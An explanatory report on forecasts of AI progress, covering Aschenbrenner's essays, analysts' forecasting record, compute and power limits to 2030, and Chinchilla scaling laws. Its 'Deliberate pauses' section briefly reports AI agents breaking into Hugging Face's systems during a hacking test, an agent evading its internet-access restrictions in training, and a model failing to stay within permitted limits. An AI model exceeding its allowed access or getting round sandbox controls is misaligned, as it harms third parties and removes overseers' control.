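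The bank's investment advice is even harder to test. The bank expects firms to split into those that adopt AI and those harmed by it, with few in between, and warns that spreading money across many shares or buying after a fall may stop working. Its example is Chegg, an education company whose share price halved in one day in May 2023 after its managers linked slower growth to ChatGPT. The example is apt, but it happened without superintelligence. 张 notes that the advice is meant to hold whether or not superintelligence arrives, so its success or failure will be little evidence for or against the scenario.

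Deutsche Bank has interests on both sides. It lends to companies that build data centres, but the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that it was considering ways to protect itself against losses on those loans, including bets against AI shares. *The Summer AI Turned Ugly* (Cox and Abrudan, September 2025) described a souring mood and growing anxiety about valuations, so Cox's earlier work doesn't read like salesmanship. Azhar sells research on fast-growing technologies, a business that benefits from interest in dramatic scenarios.

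### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He used AGI to mean models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

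He got there by counting orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which credits a better algorithm with the extra compute it would have taken to get the same result without it. The count for the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2027 runs as follows, in orders of magnitude:

| Source of gain | Rate a year | Four years at that rate | His range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 | 2 | 2–3 |
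| Algorithmic progress | 0.5 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 3–6 |

His best guess was about five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He used the same method to put the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and compared it to the gap between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. Another five should then bring a jump of the same size, from the high-school student to something like an expert.

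The yearly rates give only four orders of magnitude, which is less than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The argument depends on the best guess of five, which requires compute to grow or algorithms to improve faster than the stated rates.

Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that stop a model from using the ability it already has. Examples include training a model to follow instructions, letting it use a computer, and letting it reason for longer before it answers. He expected this to turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague. He left unhobbling out of his total, although much of his conclusion depends on it. A model can have 100,000 times more effective compute and still be useless as a colleague if it loses track of a project after an hour. Without a number for unhobbling, nobody can say how much of it was still missing in 2024 or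 is missing now.

The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the argument. GPT-4 already knew far more than any high-school student but failed at things a child can do, so its "age" depends on the task. Even if one large increase in effective compute produced a striking jump in capability, that single case doesn't show that the next increase will produce a jump of equal value, or that it will bring models to the level of a researcher.

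Aschenbrenner thought growth would slow in the 2030s, once spending on clusters could no longer multiply and developers had used up the easy gains in chips and algorithms. He therefore expected AGI either within the decade or, quite possibly, much later. By this reasoning, his forecast would be less wrong if AGI arrived a year or two after 2027 than if it hadn't arrived by 2030.

### How his dated claims have turned out

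Aschenbrenner's claims about inputs have been fairly accurate so far. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 25 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude in 28 months, or 0.6 a year. He also expected the largest cluster to grow tenfold every two years, or double about every seven months. Epoch AI finds the same rate for the largest single data centre.

| Claim in June 2024 | Due | Outcome |
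|---|---|---|
| Models would soon match experts on the GPQA science questions | Within one or two generations | Right: OpenAI's o1 did so in September 2024 |
| OpenAI's revenue would reach about $10 billion a year if its growth continued | Late 2024 or early 2025 | A few months late: June 2025 |
| The world would invest about $500 billion a year in AI | 2026 | Probably too low |
| Models would outpace many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | Right on exam questions, unproven for whole jobs |
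| Models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | Open |

新浪網 reports nearly $800 billion of capital expenditure by five American companies in 2026, which provides a rough check on the investment claim. Some of that money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but the AI share plus everyone else's spending very likely exceeds $500 billion.

Aschenbrenner's best prediction was about reasoning. He argued that models used the equivalent of only a few minutes of thought, and that letting them think for the equivalent of months would help as much as several orders of magnitude more training compute. Three months later OpenAI released o1, whose answers improved as it spent longer on a question. Deutsche Bank quotes METR's finding that the leading model's time horizon on software tasks has reached 16 hours, compared with four minutes for GPT-4, which is the kind of change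 Aschenbrenner meant by "unhobbling".

Aschenbrenner's claim about college graduates shows why capability is harder to grade. Models have overtaken most graduates on written tests in many subjects. But on the Remote Labor Index they completed only 20% of freelance projects, a rate that would disappoint an employer who had hired a graduate. Few graduates would do well on all of those projects either, because they cover a broad mix of work, some of it visual or technical. Aschenbrenner didn't specify a test, so it is defensible to say either that his claim has come true or that it hasn't.

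Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by the end of 2027. The inputs he forecast have arrived roughly on schedule, so if AGI does not, the error will be in his assumption that enough effective compute produces an AI that can do a researcher's work.

### His investment fund

Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm at about the same time as the essays, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025 and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, according to the Wall Street Journal. Its regulatory filing for the end of 2025 listed about $5.5 billion in American shares and options. Such filings count options at the full value of the underlying shares, so the fund's own money may be much less.

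Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with power and data centres, which is consistent with his essays. He therefore has a direct interest in other investors believing the essays. The investment may also be a sign of sincerity, since he stands to lose money if he is wrong.

But its returns are poor evidence about AGI. A supplier of power equipment earns money when developers build data centres, however capable the models turn out to be. 张 reports that American semiconductor shares had risen nearly sevenfold in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release, while software shares had risen only about 80%. An investor could have made a fortune by betting on the data-centre construction Aschenbrenner predicted, even if his forecast of AGI was entirely wrong. Losses would be poor evidence too. In the week of 张's article, shares in new cloud providers and memory-chip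 makers fell sharply, although no model had become less capable.

### The record of analysts' long-range forecasts

Banks and funds have made long-range forecasts of company earnings for decades, and researchers have checked them thoroughly. In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996), Rafael La Porta sorted American shares by analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth. The shares with the highest forecasts earned about 20 percentage points less over the next year than those with the lowest, apparently because investors had paid for growth that didn't come. Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer repeated the exercise in 2019 with data up to 2015. They found that the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts earned about 3% a year, while the tenth with the lowest earned about 15%.

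La Porta's evidence is indirect, because it uses share prices. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok compared forecasts with actual earnings in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003). They found that long-term forecasts were generally too high, and that the error was largest where analysts were most optimistic. Barely more than one in 32 firms had above-median earnings growth five years in a row, which is the proportion expected by chance. Sales growth was more persistent than earnings growth.

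The bias lasted. In 2010 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that over the previous 25 years analysts had typically forecast earnings growth of 10–12% a year for large American companies, while actual growth was about 6%.

Conflicts of interest explain part of this optimism. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) found that analysts were too optimistic about companies that were about to sell new shares, and that those working for the bank managing the sale were the most optimistic. But Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found that analysts at firms with no underwriting business, which earned their money from trading commissions, were more optimistic than those at firms that did underwrite. So a fund such as ARK may still have this problem even though it doesn't underwrite shares. Bordalo and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on conflicts of interest, in which analysts read too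 much into a few years of fast growth.

Analysts' earnings forecasts were too high by a factor of about two, but it would be a mistake to halve a forecast of AI capability for that reason. The strongest reason for caution is that high profits attract competitors, who push a firm's profits down, while competition among AI developers tends to push capability up. Analysts were also picking winners among thousands of firms, and some of the firms with the best recent growth had just been lucky. Training compute across a whole industry is a much steadier series, and it has kept growing for longer than most firms' earnings do.

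The finding on sales and earnings carries over better. Profits depend on sales and are harder to forecast, just as capability depends on compute and is harder to forecast. Aschenbrenner's record so far fits this pattern. His forecasts of spending and clusters have been good, but it is not yet clear whether his forecast of what the models can do is right.

Forecasters can read too much into a few good years whether they are predicting profits or AI progress. ARK's figures for matching GPT-3 came from only two years, 2020 and 2022, and Aschenbrenner's jump from preschooler to high-school student came from one pair of models. A bias of the usual size would also produce a much larger error in a compute forecast than in an earnings forecast. Forecasting 11% annual earnings growth when the actual rate is 6% gives a figure 26% too high after five years. If compute doubles each year but is forecast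 to quadruple, the forecast is 128 times too high after seven.

The forecasting record applies most directly to these forecasters' predictions about economic growth and spending. ARK's projection of 7.3% world growth is a conventional economic forecast, from a firm that gains if investors believe it. Deutsche Bank's expectation that the five largest American spenders may invest more than $1 trillion a year by around 2030 is also a conventional economic forecast. The bank notes that these companies' capital expenditure now exceeds the cash their businesses bring in, so they are borrowing more to pay for it.

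## How much compute there could be by 2030

The forecasts by Morgan Stanley, Deutsche Bank and Aschenbrenner all depend on developers getting far more compute than they have now. Whether they can get it depends on chips, power, data and money.

### Where the growth has come from

Training compute for frontier models has grown 4–5x a year, depending on which models and years one counts. It comes from more chips, faster chips, longer runs and higher utilisation, and the growth rates of these factors multiply. Epoch AI fitted a trend to three of them for the largest models since 2018:

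| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6x a year, while the direct estimate for training compute is 4.2x. They differ because developers disclose different details for different models. Utilisation may have added another 1.1x a year, but that estimate comes from only 22 models.

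Chips can probably keep getting faster until 2030. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement, which would take more than 11 years at 1.41x a year. Developers can also keep buying more chips as long as they have the money and electricity, but they can't keep making training runs longer.

### Why training runs must stop getting longer

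A developer that starts a run later can use better chips. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date T, and the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. If it buys its chips and starts at time s, the run's total compute is proportional to

e^(g × s) × (T − s)

As the developer waits, the first term rises and the second falls. Their product is largest when T − s = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g, however distant the deadline. If chips improve 1.35x a year, g is ln 1.35, or 0.30, and the best length is 3.3 years. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a slightly lower rate of improvement and gets 42.6 months (about 3.6 years) from this simplest version of the model.

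Better algorithms are a second, much stronger reason to wait. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year. This adds ln 3, or 1.10, to g, which reduces the best run length to 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

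The limit on the length of a training run depends heavily on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. If progress is 2x a year, the best length is 12 months, and if it is 6x, the best length is less than six months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the argument, put the limit at 14–15 months.

Developers may have stopped lengthening training runs well short of the limit. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If runs no longer get longer, growth in training compute falls from 4.2x to about 2.7x a year unless something else makes up the difference. To make it up with chips alone, developers would have to pay for enough chips to use 2.6x as many in a run each year, instead of 1.69x.

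### The cost of a frontier run

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a frontier model had risen 2.5x a year. By November 2026 its estimate was 3.5x a year. Over five years, the cost would grow about 100-fold at the lower rate and more than 500-fold at the higher one.

These figures count only the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up, and buying the cluster costs far more. *AI in 2030* estimates that the cluster for a run on trend in 2030 would cost $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, while developing an individual model would cost billions. A developer that can't find other profitable uses for the cluster afterwards would bear much more of the $200 billion than that.

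### Epoch AI's analysis of 2024

Epoch AI examined the physical limits on scaling in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4x a year would bring that to 2 × 10^29. Epoch examined whether power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips could support a run of that size. It used a range of values for each uncertain quantity and simulated many combinations.

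**Power.** Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be 4 times more energy-efficient, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and the run would last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

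Epoch AI based its estimate of the power available for a training run on US data-centre capacity, which was 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise it to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one training run. The full range was 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

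The range is so wide partly because the capacity left for AI is one large forecast minus another. If total capacity grows 15% a year, 30 GW is left for AI. That falls to about 11 GW if growth is 10% a year and rises to about 60 GW if it is 20%.

A single site could supply only 1 to 5 GW, so the largest runs would have to use several data centres at once. Epoch AI thought this feasible, because even centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre could synchronise in about a tenth of a second, plus the time to send the data. Power stations for the chips would also be affordable, costing about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because transmission lines take about ten years to complete and new power plants were waiting about five years for a grid connection.

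**Chips.** Forecasters count chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor as bottlenecks in production. Manufacturers' plans for both suggested that output of AI chips would grow 30–100% a year.

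Epoch AI then allowed for chips being split among competing developers, some chips being used to serve users, and training runs lasting two to nine months. Its median estimate for the largest run was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

**Data.** Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, and Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of compute. Together these give

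compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as the largest known training datasets of 2024. The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text. Images and video add about 400 trillion if each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens, which brings the total to about 900 trillion, just enough for the run.

But an image could be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and nobody knows how much video helps a model reason. Epoch AI estimated a range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute rises with the square of the data, this becomes 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, by far the widest range of the four.

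The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which is data generated by models. Epoch AI roughly calculated that generating good enough data would double the compute needed for a training run. Since then, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has turned tens of millions of human-provided tokens into trillions of generated ones when training its R1 model to reason, according to an estimate reported by Epoch AI. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and its value in other fields is less certain.

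**Latency.** A model must finish training on one batch of data before starting the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, and chips exchange results along the way. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so at some size even unlimited chips could not finish the run in time. Epoch AI put this limit at 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP, assuming that batches can grow with the model. Even the low end is about 15 times the size of the run in question, so latency is unlikely to limit training before 2030.

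| Constraint | Supply for the largest run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW, central estimate 8 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents, median 100 million | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Nine months or less to process all batches | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

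Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible. It expected power to be the first constraint to bind and chips the second. The trend gives the same figure, so Epoch AI found no physical reason for the trend to break before 2030. But the lower ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are all below 2 × 10^29, so a shortage of any one could prevent such a run.

### The estimates of 2025

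*AI in 2030* gave a similar figure, about 10^29 FLOP, and extended the 2.1x annual growth in power for the largest training runs to reach about 10 GW. Epoch AI acknowledged that anything beyond a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030.

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimated in 2025 that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The growth in power equals the growth in compute divided by the growth in both energy efficiency and run length. If compute grows 4.5x a year, efficiency 1.4x and run length 1.15x, power has to grow 2.8x a year. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated 2.2x to 2.9x.

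Its upper end is well above the 2024 analysis's 6 GW, and run length is an important reason. The 2024 analysis allowed for runs three times longer, while the 2025 study projected that they would lengthen by only 10–20% a year. Doing the same training in half the time takes twice the power, so shorter runs make the power constraint tighter.

The study forecasts demand and doesn't model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, but it found that the US could plausibly have more than 50 GW of AI data centres by 2030, compared with the 30 GW in the 2024 analysis.

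### The position in 2026

Comparing recent training runs with the trend would be the most direct check, but developers no longer publish enough to do this. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest run in Epoch AI's list. Growth of 5x a year would raise the record to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and no public estimate is close to that. The record may have stood since July 2025, or developers may have passed it without saying so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025. The 5x trend is therefore estimated mostly from older models.

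A lack of chips may explain part of the delay. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025, when a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. Developers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

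Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Another quadrupling would bring it to about 7 million by the end of 2026. An eighth of those chips, running for 100 days with eight-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation, would deliver 5 × 10^27 FLOP. So OpenAI should be able to do a training run large enough to stay on trend.

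Data centres are also keeping up with the growth in training compute. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws close to a gigawatt. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. On the same assumptions, Hyperion could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If training compute grows from Grok 4's level at 4x a year, it will reach 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP by January 2028, or 2.8 × 10^28 at 5x a year. But Meta would have to use all of Hyperion to train one model, and developers need much of their compute for serving users and running experiments.

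Chip production looks better than it did in 2024. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, two-thirds of them in that year. Annual sales of computing power are currently growing 2.5x a year. Even if they only doubled each year, the total would pass 400 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The 2024 analysis assumed that one run could use about 26% of all AI chips. That share would then be more than 100 million H100-equivalents, matching the analysis's median estimate.

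There are still shortages. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its memory output for 2026. Two months later its American rival Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers to supply more to data centres. By May 2026 the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. The power shortfall that Morgan Stanley projects would add to the problem. Shortages like these reflect strong demand but also limit growth. So far they have raised prices without stopping construction.

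### Forecasts of capital expenditure

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to $195–205 billion.

Analysts underestimated this growth in spending. According to Goldman Sachs, their consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that the largest spenders would increase capex by about 20% that year. The actual increase was more than 50% both times. Forecasts of company earnings, by contrast, have been too high. The capex forecasts may have been too low because analysts stayed close to the spending plans that companies had already announced.

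Goldman Sachs nevertheless expects a sharp slowdown, with capex growth falling from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. Since the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys rises about 1.49x a year, we can convert this into growth in the compute that companies buy:

| Year | Growth in capex | Growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 3.0x |
| 2027 | 54% | 2.3x |
| 2028 | 12% | 1.7x |

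If Goldman Sachs's capex forecast for 2028 is too low by as much as the consensus was in 2024 and 2025, capex will grow about 40% instead of 12%, and new compute will grow about 2.1x. That is still slower than the present 2.5x, and about half the 4x needed to continue the trend in training compute.

### Whether revenue can pay for the trend

*AI in 2030* argues that AI revenue, which had been roughly tripling each year, would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 and so justify the spending. To judge whether such growth can last, we can look at base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before.

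In 2025, Counterpoint Global, an investment team at Morgan Stanley, compared OpenAI's revenue plan with the growth of American public companies since 1950. OpenAI planned to increase its revenue from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or by 108% a year for five years. The team found no company of similar starting size that had grown so fast for so long.

Finding zero cases is a good reason to doubt the plan, but it doesn't show how unlikely the plan is, because few of those companies sold anything like a new general-purpose technology. OpenAI has also been well ahead of the plan so far. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. If that is right, OpenAI needs to grow only about 30% a year to reach $145 billion in 2029. Anthropic has grown even faster. Its annualised revenue grew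 tenfold in 2025, which Epoch AI describes as the fastest growth of any company its size, and then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Yet even if OpenAI meets its revenue plan, that revenue would not be enough to keep tripling its compute spending every year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If it triples spending again, it will spend $150 billion in 2027, more than its planned revenue for 2029. Two more years of tripling would bring spending to $1.35 trillion in 2029. Either revenue would have to keep tripling too, far beyond the plan that Counterpoint Global already found unprecedented, or investors would have to cover a rapidly growing gap.

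### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their share grows by a third each year, they will have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

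By 2027 the industry may be spending $1 trillion a year on AI. To keep increasing new compute 4x a year after that, it would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 each year, even if chips provided 1.49x as much compute per dollar each year. It would spend $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output. No industry could do that unless AI had already transformed the economy.

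Construction times may slow growth even earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and larger expansions take longer. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. If each tenfold increase in scale adds a year, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. Developers could delay the slowdown in training runs by a year or two if they gave those runs a larger share of their chips.

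In his May 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about compute, argued that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. He expected the next increase of the same size to take until about 2050. Simple arithmetic supports a date around then. At 5x a year, compute grows a thousandfold in a little over four years. If budgets stop growing and the only gain is that each dollar buys 1.49x as much compute every year, the same increase takes 17 years.

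More recently, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimated that developers could build models with 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. These are rough guesses, since developers don't disclose the size of their largest models.

The first of several replies is that lead times can shrink. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Evidence since 2025 supports this. The article on lead times assumed that OpenAI's compute spending would grow 2.2x a year, but that spending is tripling each year. The same article expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI now expects a very large part of it, if not all, by January 2028.

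If companies spent the same amount every year, compute would still grow, though more slowly, because they would add each year's better chips to the ones they already have. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, even though it considers the present growth in compute unsustainable.

The most ambitious reply is that AI could earn enough to pay for the investment. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, as Epoch AI points out, so an AI that could replace even a modest part of their work would justify investing trillions. This may be true, but it is a weak defence of a compute forecast, because it assumes that AI will gain the capabilities that the extra compute is supposed to produce, and early enough to pay for that compute.

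If training compute grows 4x a year from Grok 4 until the end of 2027, and then only 1.7x a year (the growth in new compute that Goldman Sachs's forecast implies for 2028), the largest run of mid-2030 would use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. That is more than half of the 10^29 in *AI in 2030*, but only about an eighth of what uninterrupted growth from Grok 4 would give. Under the rule that ten times the compute doubles capability, capability would then be a little less than one doubling lower than without the slowdown, though the slowdown would matter much more later in the 2030s.

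### Deliberate pauses

All of these arguments assume that developers will train the largest models they can afford, but in 2026 some chose not to. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

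OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

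A trend fitted to past training runs can't account for safety pauses, because developers had not held back their largest runs for safety reasons in the years it covers. But short pauses make little difference to a forecast for 2030. If compute grows 5x a year, a two-week delay lowers the compute of the largest run on any given date by about 6%, and a six-month delay lowers it by more than half. Even that loss may be temporary, because chips keep arriving during a pause and the developer can use them in a larger run afterwards. If the pause makes investors cancel data centres, the loss will last longer.

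The record for training compute also belongs to whichever developer trains the largest model, so a pause by one company lowers it only if the others hold back too. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors.

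## What ten times more compute does to a model's error

Extra compute matters to a forecast only if it makes models better. The training experiments behind scaling laws provide the most precise evidence that it does.

### What loss measures

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0 if p is 100%, 0.69 if p is 50%, and 4.6 if p is 1%. Researchers average this loss, measured in nats, over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. A model with a loss of 2 nats is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among e^2, or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

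No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "She was born in", even a perfect predictor can't know which town comes next. The loss therefore has a floor, and only the part above it, called the reducible loss, can fall.

The reducible loss follows a power law, so multiplying a model's size or data by a fixed factor removes the same percentage of the part of the loss that depends on it. One explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns and many rarer ones. A larger model has room for more patterns, and a larger dataset contains more examples of them, but each additional pattern is rarer and improves fewer predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) describes simplified mathematical models of training that work this way. In these models, if the importance of successive patterns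 falls as a power law, so does the loss. This explains the shape of the curve, but researchers still have to measure its steepness.

### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

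L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from training it on too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At the floor of 1.69 nats, a model would still be choosing among the equivalent of 5.4 equally likely tokens.

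Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much calculation, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail for six models, and their totals were within 10% of 6ND.

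### How the formula corrected earlier work

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should each be about 3.2 times as large.

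The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a model they assessed partway through had not yet trained at the lower rates. This made short training look worse than it was, so they underestimated how well a model could do with less data. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

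DeepMind tested the new advice against Gopher, its model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, limited data added 0.22 nats to Gopher's error and limited size added only 0.05. DeepMind then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, this lowers the error from limited data to 0.14 nats and raises the error from limited size to 0.09. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The formula is often called the Chinchilla scaling law after this model.

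The constants themselves contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants give about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's two other methods.

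| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

B is very uncertain, but it affects only the level of the loss. The effect of multiplying compute depends on α and β, which the data determine much more precisely.

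### From the formula to a tenfold increase

Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget C and wants the lowest loss. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model means less data. The best split is the point where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost data would cost:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that α and β are nearly equal in practice, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant. Putting the best N and D back into the formula makes both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

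L − E = K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant. With DeepMind's unrounded exponents, γ is 0.3392 × 0.2849 / 0.6241, or 0.155. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by 30%, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes 88 times the compute, or 2^(1/γ).

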